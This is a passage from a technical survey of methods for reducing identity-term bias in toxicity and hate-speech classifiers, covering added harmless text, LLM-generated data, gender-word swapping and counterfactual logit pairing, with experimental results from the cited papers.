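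Wikipedia articles are more formal than comments, rarely address anyone as "you" and contain few spelling mistakes. A network trained on them as non-toxic examples might learn only that encyclopedic prose is non-toxic, which wouldn't help it classify forum comments.

Adding the random control's 4,620 passages, which had the same formal style, raised the FPED slightly, so formal style alone doesn't explain why the chosen passages lowered it. The identity terms in those passages must have caused the reduction.

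But a model could also learn a combination, treating "gay" as harmless in formal prose and as toxic in conversation. The control can't rule this out, because few of its random passages would have contained the word. The template sentences offer some evidence against it, because many are conversational ("I am a gay person, ask me anything") and the treated model made fewer mistakes on them. So at least part of what the model learned from articles carried over to another style, though how much is unknown. The difference in style may partly explain the 71% of the FPED that remained and the small change on longer comments in Perspective, but both have other possible explanations.

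A direct test would compare equal numbers of article passages and harmless forum comments, matched by term and length. Dixon and colleagues lacked a supply of such comments. The later Civil Comments collection makes the test much easier because it has roughly 7,900 harmless comments that refer to homosexuality. That is more than Dixon and colleagues needed to add for "gay" in the Wikipedia data, although not all of the comments contain that word. Developers who train on a small or skewed collection can now borrow real comments for many groups before turning to articles.

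They can also paraphrase the harmless comments they already have. This keeps the tone of the forum but adds limited variety, because paraphrases of 370 comments still cover the same 370 points.

### Replies to hate speech

Counter-narratives answer hateful posts with facts and arguments. They name the attacked group and often discuss the same stereotypes as the attack, but are not hateful themselves. A model can't distinguish them from attacks by topic alone, which makes them harder examples than most encyclopedia articles.

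Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, added such examples to a set of 5,409 Civil Comments posts. Their task was to detect prejudice against a group, which overlaps with toxicity but isn't the same. For example, "All Asian people are bad drivers" is prejudiced without being rude. They had selected posts that earlier annotators considered attacks on an identity, and 80% of the set was prejudiced. A model trained on these posts, based on the 2018 language model BERT, labelled almost everything as prejudiced, including "Quran is a holy book", "Do they come in men's sizes?" and a sentence about black holes.

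The researchers added 7,219 counter-narratives from two existing collections. The model then classified all three of those sentences correctly, and the F1 score of their best model rose from 0.64 to 0.86. The amount of text added for each group depended on what the collections contained, so some groups received far more than others. The table shows how the additions changed the share of prejudiced texts for each group, calculated from the researchers' counts, and the AUCs after treatment. A low BNSP AUC here suggests that the model missed prejudice.

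| Group | Texts added | Share prejudiced, before | Share prejudiced, after | BPSN AUC, after | BNSP AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 352 | 80% | 63% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| LGBT | 617 | 77% | 43% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| female | 661 | 76% | 36% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Jewish | 593 | 74% | 23% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Muslim | 4,996 | 87% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Before treatment, the BPSN AUC was 0.50 for the Black and Jewish groups, no better than guessing, and between 0.81 and 0.83 for the others. Every group improved on both measures, but the remaining errors differed. The model tended to score harmless texts too high for groups whose texts were still mostly prejudiced, and it misjudged prejudiced texts for groups where the additions had made them a small minority. Five groups are not many, but this pattern is what we would expect if the amount added matters, and it's a good reason to set a target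 share for each group instead of adding whatever is available.

The size of the overall gain is less certain. Sahoo and colleagues describe adding the counter-narratives to the whole dataset. If some ended up in the test set, part of the improvement may come from the easy task of telling polished replies from forum comments. The experiment also had no control that added neutral text on other subjects, so it can't separate the effect of the identity terms from the effect of having more non-prejudiced examples.

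### Examples written by language models

A language model can write harmless sentences about any group, in any style and at any length, so a developer doesn't have to depend on what people have already written. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) were early to do this on a large scale in *ToxiGen*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be harmless and half meant to be toxic. They wanted toxic statements without slurs or swearwords, so that a classifier would have to learn from the meaning.

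For the harmless half, the researchers first collected sentences about each group from blogs and news articles. They showed some of these to GPT-3, which wrote similar ones, and added the best of those to their examples. Once they had 20 to 50 examples per group, they used them to prompt GPT-3 to write more than 10,000 new sentences about each group.

About 14,000 of the statements came from a second procedure called ALICE, which uses both GPT-3 and a toxicity classifier to choose words. At each step, the program keeps the continuations with the best combined score, which gives equal weight to the probability GPT-3 assigns to the text and the classifier's score. To produce difficult harmless sentences, the researchers gave GPT-3 harmless examples and favored text that the classifier scored as toxic. The results are meant to be the classifier's own false positives, the kind of examples missing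 from its training data.

Nobody read most of the statements, so each one is labelled according to the prompt used to generate it. In a check of 250 statements, human readers agreed that 95.2% of those from harmless prompts were harmless, or 92.1% of those generated with ALICE. That is worse than the 99.5% for Wikipedia articles but probably good enough. The toxic labels are less reliable, since readers agreed with only 67.7% of them, and with 40.3% for statements generated with ALICE. A developer who adds both halves therefore adds many statements about minorities that are labelled toxic but that readers would not consider toxic. These train the classifier to associate minorities with toxicity, which is the association the added data is supposed to remove. Adding only the harmless half avoids this problem.

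Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers on ToxiGen. The table shows the classifiers' AUC on three collections of human-written text and on ToxiGen's test statements, before and after fine-tuning.

| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
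| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The gains are substantial on human-written text but far larger on machine-written text. Much of what the classifiers learned must have been specific to GPT-3's sentences, so the question about style applies to generated text as well as to encyclopedia articles. Overall AUCs also don't show whether the classifiers stopped flagging harmless sentences about minorities or just got better at detecting veiled insults.

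Newer work tries to make the text more varied and the labels more reliable. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short monologues in which an invented character gives a positive or negative opinion of one of 34 groups. They based some characters on hateful posts from the forum 4chan and took the others from a general collection. Several automatic judges then labelled each text, so a mild monologue could be labelled non-hateful even if the prompt asked for a negative opinion. From 791,000 texts, they selected 67,000, balanced across groups.

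Training on these raised the average F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 70.7% to 78.4% on four outside test sets. An F1 score can rise because a model finds more hate speech, so this isn't direct evidence of fewer false positives on identity terms. Another result is more relevant to choosing the term list: when detectors did badly on a group, training on texts about all 34 groups worked better than adding texts about that group alone. Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, had added text only for the most skewed terms.

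The groups that need added examples may also have changed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, and found that its F1 score was lowest for texts about straight people (63.5%) and highest for texts about Christians (92.8%). A list of terms based on the skew in old Wikipedia comments would not have included "straight".

If a developer uses an automatic judge to label new training text, the classifier may pick up the judge's errors, which can vary by identity group. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared labels from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with human labels on 7,838 generated texts. The model labeled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. Its F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.76 for texts about Black or Asian people.

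The same experiment suggests that non-hateful examples have become easier to produce than hateful ones. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote no hate speech in response to 1,836 prompts each, even when the researchers tried to get around their safeguards. All three did write hundreds of usable non-hateful texts, the only kind that supplementation in its original form requires.

Adding plain sentences about each group may help less when the classifier is a large language model. In the four models that Wang and Song tested, differences in false positives between groups mostly shrank toward zero when the sentences were identical except for the group mentioned. One of the models, MiniMax, also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that repeat a hateful remark in order to oppose it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. For fine-tuning such a model, replies that quote hate speech to oppose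 it would probably be more useful than thousands more sentences like "I am a gay man".

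## Swapping gendered words in the training text

Counterfactual augmentation swaps identity terms in the texts a developer already has, including the toxic ones, so unlike supplementation, it doesn't need new harmless text. Much of the early work was on gender, because English has ready-made pairs such as "he" and "she".

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, define the method in one line. If *D* is a collection of texts *x* with labels *y*, and *c*(*x*) is the text after the swap, the new training set is

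*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}

In practice, a developer does the following:

1. Make a list of word pairs that differ only in gender, such as "father" and "mother".
2. Replace every listed word in a text with its partner, in both directions and in a single pass. With two passes, "men and women" would first become "women and women" and then "men and men".
3. Add the changed text to the training set with the original's label, and keep the original.

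### Why the link between gender and label disappears

A model that Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, describe had been trained on sexist tweets and classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. Suppose its training data included the tweet "women are terrible drivers", labelled sexist. The model can lower its loss on this tweet by raising the score for "women" or for "terrible drivers". The swap adds "men are terrible drivers" with the same label. Raising the score for "women" does nothing for the copy, but raising it for "terrible drivers" lowers the loss on both. (Whether the copy deserves the label is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

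Here is an invented collection of 1,000 sexist and 2,000 other tweets, in which no tweet mentions both genders.

| Tweets with | Sexist, before | Other, before | Share sexist, before | Sexist, after | Other, after | Share sexist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a female word | 600 | 200 | 75% | 700 | 500 | 58% |
| a male word | 100 | 300 | 25% | 700 | 500 | 58% |
| neither | 300 | 1,500 | 17% | 600 | 3,000 | 17% |

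After the swap, whether a tweet says "she" or "he" doesn't help predict the label. But both words are still much more common in sexist tweets than in others, so a model can learn to treat any mention of gender as a sign of sexism. Swapping makes the share of sexist tweets the same for both words, whereas supplementation aims to bring the share for a term down to the share in the whole collection.

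The same point can be put as a formula. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider a feature *s*, such as a female word, that is related to the rest of the text only through the label. A model that fits its training data perfectly then adds a constant to the log-odds of its score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), whenever the feature is present:

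λ(*s*) = ln [ P(*s* | toxic) / P(*s* | non-toxic) ]

In the example, λ is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for female words and ln(0.1/0.15) = −0.41 for male words. After the swap, λ has the same nonzero value, 1.03, for both.

### The word list

Lu and colleagues wrote their list of word pairs by hand. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) count 124 pairs and point out some bad ones. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, which it no longer is, and the swapped copies may teach a model the old meaning. The list also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", though the words in each pair name different jobs.

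The word list also has no insults, so a word like "feminazi" would stay in the swapped copy while the pronouns around it changed. Because the list pairs each word with one of the opposite gender, the method doesn't address bias against non-binary people.

### Pronouns, names and impossible sentences

"Her" can correspond to "his" or "him". In "her teacher was proud of her", the first "her" corresponds to "his" and the second to "him". Lu and colleagues distinguish the two with part-of-speech tags, which mark whether the word is a possessive or an object. A newer program, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), uses the neighbouring words instead. It changes "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" everywhere else. It does not change quotations or web addresses.

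Proper names make swapping harder, because changing the title in "Queen Elizabeth" gives "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore leave a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper name. Identifying which words refer to the same person is called coreference resolution. The paper's main dataset came with this information, but a developer with a collection of comments would need a program to work it out, and the program would make mistakes.

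The rule keeps sentences sensible but leaves much of the bias in place. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text that describes Tom as a "successful and powerful executive" and refers to him as "he". The rule prevents the swap, so the copy repeats the link between "he" and "executive". They say this could strengthen the bias. The repetition does raise the raw counts, but if the whole collection is doubled, the proportions for such texts don't change.

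In Lu and colleagues' own tests, swapping reduced bias less when it included the repairs for grammar and names. They trained a small language model, which predicts the next word of a text, and measured how much its predictions of occupations depended on whether the sentence began with a male or a female word. Plain swapping cut this measure from 0.054 to 0.008, while swapping with the repairs cut it only to 0.029. The comparison somewhat favours plain swapping, because the test sentences were made the same way. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed with either method.

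Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap first names as well. They take the 2,500 most common male and female first names from US Social Security records and pair names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair "Taylor", which both men and women use, with "John", and some male Taylors would become Johns. Matching on gender alone could pair "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in texts that had been about men. An algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance on the two measures. Another program checks that a word such as "Rose" or "Mark" is used as a name in the sentence.

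One test of these methods used word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. It measured whether maths words were closer to male words and art words to female ones, with 0 meaning no difference. On a collection of news articles, the score was 1.32 without treatment, 0.67 with plain swapping, 1.16 with the coreference rule and −0.49 with paired names. Every method did worse on Wikipedia, where paired names only reduced the score from 1.64 to 1.06.

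None of this work used a toxicity classifier. Names probably matter for toxicity classifiers too, since Prabhakaran and colleagues found that inserting a public figure's name can change a toxicity score. The swap may turn a comment about a real politician into one about a person who doesn't exist, but the classifier only has to learn whether the comment is abusive.

Some swaps produce sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as "he gives birth in May". Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention "breastfeed" and "uterus" as words with no sensible counterpart. The simplest fix is not to make swapped copies of such texts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, leaves 22 test cases unswapped because they involve pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. In toxicity data, a few odd sentences with correct labels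 probably do little harm, though some may read as mockery where the original didn't.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing one noun isn't enough. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with four changed words. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, do this in four steps:

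1. Analyse the sentence to find each word's base form, its grammatical tags and the words it depends on.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags have to change.
4. Generate the new form of each word from its base form and new tag.

The third step uses a statistical model called a Markov random field. The model has a factor for every pair of grammatically connected words, which is high if their tags fit together, as when an adjective has the same gender as its noun. Each word also has a factor that is higher if its tag stays the same, so that "es" doesn't change without a reason. The program multiplies the factors and picks the combination of tags with the highest product.

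The program got about 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew on sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Simple hand-written agreement rules got 86% and 84%, so the gain is modest. In sentences like "he is an engineer and a writer", the program may change "engineer" but leave "writer" masculine.

A Spanish language model trained on plain word swaps gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno". The four-step method made correct phrases more probable again. It also reduced gender stereotyping across four languages by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5 in Spanish. Bad grammar may harm a classifier less because it doesn't have to write grammatical sentences, but Zmigrod and colleagues didn't test any classifiers.

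### Adding copies or replacing texts

Adding a copy of every text doubles the collection and roughly doubles the training time. It also gives the text strange statistics. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that almost every word count becomes even, no word occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is far too small for a collection of that length.

They propose *counterfactual data substitution* instead. The program has a 50% chance of swapping all the gendered words in each document, and otherwise leaves the document alone. The collection stays the same size, and each document stays internally consistent. In their tests of direct bias in embeddings, substitution did better than adding copies in 80% of comparisons, excluding one test in which the two were indistinguishable. Many of the differences were too small to be significant.

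Substitution balances the data only approximately. In the invented example, about 350 of the 700 sexist tweets with a gendered word would end up with a female word, give or take 13 or so, which is close enough. But if only 20 texts contain a rarer word pair, a split of 13 to 7 wouldn't be unusual, whereas copying would have given exactly 20 of each.

Developers who add copies often want to save time by copying only the texts that contain a listed word. If those texts are more toxic than the rest, this raises the toxic share of the training data. In the example, it would add 700 sexist tweets and 500 others, raising the sexist share of the collection from 33% to 40%. Copying every text or using substitution would keep the share at 33%.

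The share of texts to swap is therefore adjustable, and half is the natural choice for substitution. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness methods, offers a "one-sided" version that discards the original texts and keeps only the swapped ones. Using this version on the whole training set of a new classifier would reverse the bias, so that 75% of tweets with male words would be sexist, compared with 25% of those with female words. The one-sided version makes more sense as extra training for a model already trained on the originals.

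### The experiment on sexist tweets

Park and colleagues tested swapping gendered words on an abuse classifier. They used about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, which earlier researchers had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". The word pairs came from a crowdsourced list, and Park and colleagues mention no special treatment of names.

They compared three networks that predate large language models: a convolutional network (CNN), a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a text word by word, and a GRU with attention, which learns to give some words more weight. They also tried *debiased embeddings*, word vectors from which earlier researchers had removed the component that distinguishes male from female words. To test for bias, they made 576 pairs of sentences by filling templates with male and female terms.

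| Model | Treatment | FNED | FPED | AUC on tweets | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | none | 0.305 | 0.263 | 0.906 | 0.635 |
| CNN | debiased embeddings | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.902 | 0.627 |
| CNN | swapping | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.898 | 0.676 |
| CNN | both | 0.157 | 0.096 | 0.895 | 0.647 |
| GRU | none | 0.301 | 0.254 | 0.887 | 0.633 |
| GRU | debiased embeddings | 0.274 | 0.270 | 0.882 | 0.658 |
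| GRU | swapping | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.879 | 0.657 |
| GRU | both | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| GRU with attention | none | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.890 | 0.631 |
| GRU with attention | debiased embeddings | 0.291 | 0.330 | 0.885 | 0.656 |
| GRU with attention | swapping | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.879 | 0.667 |
| GRU with attention | both | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.877 | 0.689 |

These equality differences are easier to interpret than those of Dixon and colleagues because they compare only two groups of equal size. The overall rate is halfway between the two groups' rates, so the two distances from it add up to the gap between the groups. The untreated GRU wrongly flagged harmless sentences about women roughly 25 percentage points more often than the same sentences about men. Swapping cut this gap to 4 points, and the AUC on ordinary tweets fell by 0.008.

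Debiased embeddings alone did little to reduce bias and widened the gap in false positives in all three networks, presumably because the tweets still linked female words with sexism and the networks learned the link again. They did help when combined with swapping, possibly because swapping leaves words such as "feminazi" unchanged. If the embedding of "woman" is close to the embeddings of such words, a network can give "woman" some of the score it gives them, and debiasing would increase the distance.

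Bias fell least in the CNN, where the gap in false positives was still 10 points after swapping. Park and colleagues suspect this is because a CNN keeps only the strongest match for each pattern it detects, so a single gendered word can have a large effect on the score. Attention can have a similar effect because it also lets a few words dominate. The order of the results fits this explanation, but three networks and one dataset are limited evidence.

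The last column of the table is less encouraging. Even with both treatments, the GRU ranked an abusive template sentence above a harmless one only two times out of three. It treated men and women almost equally, and it was bad at classifying sentences about either. This is what the invented example would lead us to expect, since swapping does not make gendered words as a whole less suspicious. The classifier was also trained to find sexism, while many of the abusive templates were general insults. (In a later experiment, which the section on weighting covers, swapping even lowered the AUC on templates.)

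Park and colleagues got better results on the templates by first training the networks on 60,000 tweets from a less biased collection. When they added this step to swapping, the GRU's AUC on the templates rose from 0.657 to 0.768. But the gap in false positives went back up from 4 points to 9.5, and the AUC on the sexist tweets fell further, to 0.862.

### Swaps written by language models

A large language model could in principle handle pronouns, names and grammar without special rules, but it may also change things it shouldn't. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that swaps genders in classic novels, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't do the swaps reliably. They tend to avoid phrases that are rare in ordinary text, and their errors are hard to find among thousands of intended changes. The project uses rules instead. So does *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual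 Invariance*, partly because of cost and partly because a language model might introduce demographic changes of its own. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) combines the two approaches by giving the language model a list of candidate words, from which the model chooses the one that fits the sentence.

There is little evidence so far that machine-written swaps make better classifiers. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in news commentary, then had Llama 3 rewrite each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of rewrites that the model they were debiasing was most uncertain about. On a test of general language ability, which checks whether BERT rates meaningful sentences as more likely than meaningless ones, BERT scored 79.9 before debiasing,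 68.4 after training on plain swaps and 78.7 after training on the rewrites. But when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise occupations from biographies, the gap between men and women was about the same with rewrites as with plain swaps.

In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) report a clearer accuracy advantage for GPT-4 paraphrases over plain swaps. Their classifier was 96.7% accurate without treatment, 95.6% with plain swaps and 99.1% with paraphrases. The accuracy gap between sentences about men and women was 7.2, 0.7 and 1.9 points respectively, so plain swaps still narrowed it most. However, the classifier was a simple logistic regression that only had to detect whether a short sentence mentions cash, so these results are weak evidence about toxicity detection.

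The test closest to toxicity detection is in Dutch. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) started with 2,649 posts containing terms for social groups, including gender, and swapped those terms in four ways. In the first two, a language model chose the new term, either freely or from a list. In the third, a program took it from a dictionary sorted by group and part of speech. In the fourth, a program tried every term and kept those that made the sentence at least as probable as the original. They then fine-tuned BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on each set, and accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%.

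On harmless template sentences, swapping one gender term for another changed the untreated model's answer by 0.07 on average, and all four treatments reduced this to zero. On toxic sentences, the treatments raised the average change from 0.10 to between 0.21 and 0.25. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. Another possible reason is that the untreated model flagged so much that it had little room to treat groups differently. It caught 91% of offensive posts, compared with about 80% for the treated models.

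The language models wrote better Dutch than the programs, but the probability filter produced the fairest classifier, despite generating many ungrammatical sentences. Across all groups, it reduced the *equalized odds difference*, which compares error rates between groups, from 0.53 to 0.11. The difference fell to 0.18 when a language model had free choice, 0.25 when it chose from a list and 0.36 with the dictionary. The filter also produced 49,104 posts, two to three times as many as any other method, which may explain its lead.

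Matton and colleagues provide the best evidence that current models can write usable swaps. They fine-tuned six open language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In one training set, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. In the other, the genders were balanced. The balanced set needed several hundred biographies of male paralegals, but the original data had only 173 for training, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus rewrite biographies of women as biographies of men. They used equal numbers of edited attorney and paralegal biographies so that signs of editing would not reveal the occupation.

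On a test set with the genders reversed, the models trained on skewed data had an average AUC of 0.271, far worse than guessing, because they relied on gender. Those trained on balanced data reached 0.938. With a second way of fine-tuning, the figures were 0.378 and 0.945. This shows that language models far larger than Park's networks still learn to rely on gender when it predicts the label in the training data. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rewritten texts, and the same model rewrote most of the test texts about male paralegals.

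The same researchers also tried swapping gendered words when using the model instead of when training it. They gave the unchanged skewed model a male and a female version of each biography and averaged the two scores. The AUC was 0.913 with the first fine-tuning method and 0.945 with the second, close to the AUCs of the balanced models. This may be the easiest option for a developer who can't retrain a classifier, though it requires swapping the words in every text and scoring both versions.

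Developers can also swap gendered words in the text used to pretrain a language model, before building a classifier on it. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that swapping pronouns in pretraining documents about stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in models of two sizes. A toxicity classifier built on such a model might start with less bias, but it could relearn bias from skewed comments, as Park's networks did with debiased embeddings.

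Park's networks flagged sentences about women too readily, but some of the current models that Wang and Song tested missed hatred of women unusually often. Of the 32 hateful statements about women that the model Hy4 missed, nine had altered spelling, but eight were plain expressions of dislike. Unlike adding harmless sentences, adding gender-swapped copies of toxic texts would at least target this error, because the model would train on the same insult about both genders with the same label.

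## Swaps among many identity groups, and labels that should not carry over

With two genders, every text has one swapped copy. With the 50 identity terms that Dixon and colleagues used, a text containing one term has 49 possible swapped copies, and a text containing two has up to 2,499. A developer must then decide how many copies to make. Swapping also becomes riskier, because a sentence that insults one group may be harmless or make no sense when it names another.

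### How many copies are enough

Garg and colleagues trained their models with a list of 35 terms. Suppose a collection has the 868 Wikipedia comments with "gay", 498 of them toxic, and a hypothetical 10,000 comments that each contain one of the other 34 terms, 10% of them toxic. The table shows how the toxic share of comments with "gay" changes if we add copies of every comment, replacing its term with others chosen at random.

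| Copies per comment | Copies in total | Toxic share for "gay" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 57% |
| 1 | 10,868 | 45% |
| 5 | 54,340 | 28% |
| 34 (all other terms) | 369,512 | 14% |

With all 34 copies of each comment, every sentence appears once with each term, so all the terms have the same toxic share. Two genders require only one copy per comment, but here equal shares require about 370,000 extra texts, more than twice the size of the whole Wikipedia collection. Making one copy per comment adds far fewer texts but leaves most of the skew, because the data still includes the 868 original comments with "gay" and gains only about 290 new ones with that term.

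A developer could instead replace the term in each comment with a random one from the list, much as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did for gender. Each term would then appear in about 310 comments, about 14% of them toxic, and the dataset would stay the same size. But nearly all the sentences about each group would be artificial.

### Texts with several identity words

Swapping one identity word at a time often produces nonsense. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church, which becomes a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. His program swaps identity words singly and together, and uses a grammar checker and language models to discard unrealistic results.

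The number of combinations grows quickly with each identity word, so Lohia treats independent clauses separately. "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has four identity words. If each has one alternative, there are 15 possible copies, but the program makes only six, three for each clause.

Lohia also changes other words that strongly affect the classifier's answer. "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman", and the copy keeps the original's label. Keeping the label is a bad idea for toxicity classification, because replacing "polite" with "rude" can turn a harmless comment into an insult.

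Some identity terms have unrelated meanings, so a simple word-swapping program will turn "white house" into "black house". Some references to a group don't appear on any word list. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues point out in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) that people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender athletes, so swapping one word for the other doesn't change the subject.

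The researchers asked LaMDA, a Google language model, to rewrite harmless comments so that they no longer referred to a particular group. Three of the researchers then judged whether each rewrite was fluent, had dropped the reference, and had kept the label and most of the meaning. For comments about Islam, 62% of the rewrites passed, compared with 84.5% of swaps from a word list. For comments about Jewish, transgender, and gay or bisexual people, the two methods did about equally well, with pass rates between 35% and 51%. However, the researchers judged only 20 word-list swaps for each of these groups.

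Fryer and colleagues tested Perspective API on the texts that passed. Removing the reference to Islam with LaMDA lowered the toxicity score by 0.15 on average, while replacing it with a reference to Christianity lowered it by only 0.08. They suggest that the classifier may have scored all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic. Swapping one religion for another can't reveal or correct such a bias.

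### Sentences that do not deserve the same label

Swapping the identity term in a sentence can remove the insult, as when "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight." Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. If a developer makes copies of "That's so gay" with 49 other identity terms in place of "gay" and keeps the toxic label, the model trains on "That's so straight" and "That's so Canadian" as examples of toxicity.

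The problem mostly affects toxic comments. If a comment is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group, most swaps make it harmless or meaningless, so the label is wrong for most of the copies. Only a few swaps are likely to turn a harmless comment into an attack. Garg and colleagues therefore also tried a version of their method that swaps terms only in non-toxic comments. This version can still mislabel some copies, since a swap can turn "black power" into "white power".

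Leaving all toxic comments out of the swaps avoids the mislabeled copies but also loses useful ones. For example, "gay people are gross and universally terrible" should keep its toxic label whichever group is swapped in.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three treatments on the Wikipedia comments:

- *Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The model can tell that a text mentions a group but not which one, although other words may give it away.
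- *Counterfactual augmentation* adds swapped copies with the original's label.
- *Counterfactual logit pairing* adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model gives a text and its swapped copy different scores.

For a text *x* with label *y* and a randomly chosen swapped copy *x′*, the loss with pairing is

*J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)|

Here *J* is the usual cross-entropy, *g* is the logit (the log-odds of the score *f*), and λ (lambda) is the weight on the penalty. The untreated model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Their logits are 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The first sentence is harmless, so its cross-entropy is 3.9. With λ = 1, the penalty adds 7.8, twice the cross-entropy. With λ = 0.05, it adds only 0.39.

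When the pair is asymmetric, augmentation gives the copy the wrong label, so it trains the model to call "That's so straight" toxic. Pairing gives the copy no label and only trains the model to give both sentences the same score, which the model can do by lowering the score for "That's so gay". We therefore expect augmentation to cause more false positives and pairing to cause more false negatives.

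### What the treatments did to the scores

The researchers trained each version of their convolutional network ten times. The table shows the average counterfactual gap for the 35 training terms, on template sentences and on real comments from the private forum dataset.

| Treatment | Real, non-toxic | Templates, non-toxic | Templates, toxic | Real, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
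| blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.155 |
| pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.165 |
| pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| pairing, λ = 1, non-toxic comments only | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

Augmentation hardly helped on harmless real comments and widened the gap on harmless templates. The paper doesn't explain why or state how many copies were added. If there was only one copy per comment, much of the original skew would have remained, as in the invented example. That could explain the small improvement on real comments, but not the wider gap on templates.

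The scores for individual sentences show what a gap of zero can hide. "Christian" was not in the training list.

| Some people are ... | Untreated | Blindness | Augmentation | Pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

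At a threshold of 0.5, the untreated model flags only the sentence about gay people. The blind model treats the first four groups equally by flagging the sentence about each. Pairing is better here because it makes the scores similar and low.

### The cost in missed abuse

The AUC on ordinary Wikipedia test comments was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model. Few of those comments contain identity terms, so the AUC may not reflect how the treatments affect comments that do. Among comments with identity terms, the models with smaller gaps recognised more of the harmless ones but missed more of the toxic ones.

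Garg and colleagues looked at the comments on which the untreated model and the paired model with λ = 5 disagreed. Of the toxic comments with identity terms, the paired model missed 83 that the untreated model caught, and caught 20 that the untreated model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, while none of the 20 did. Misses like these 27 are expected when a model ignores which group a comment names.

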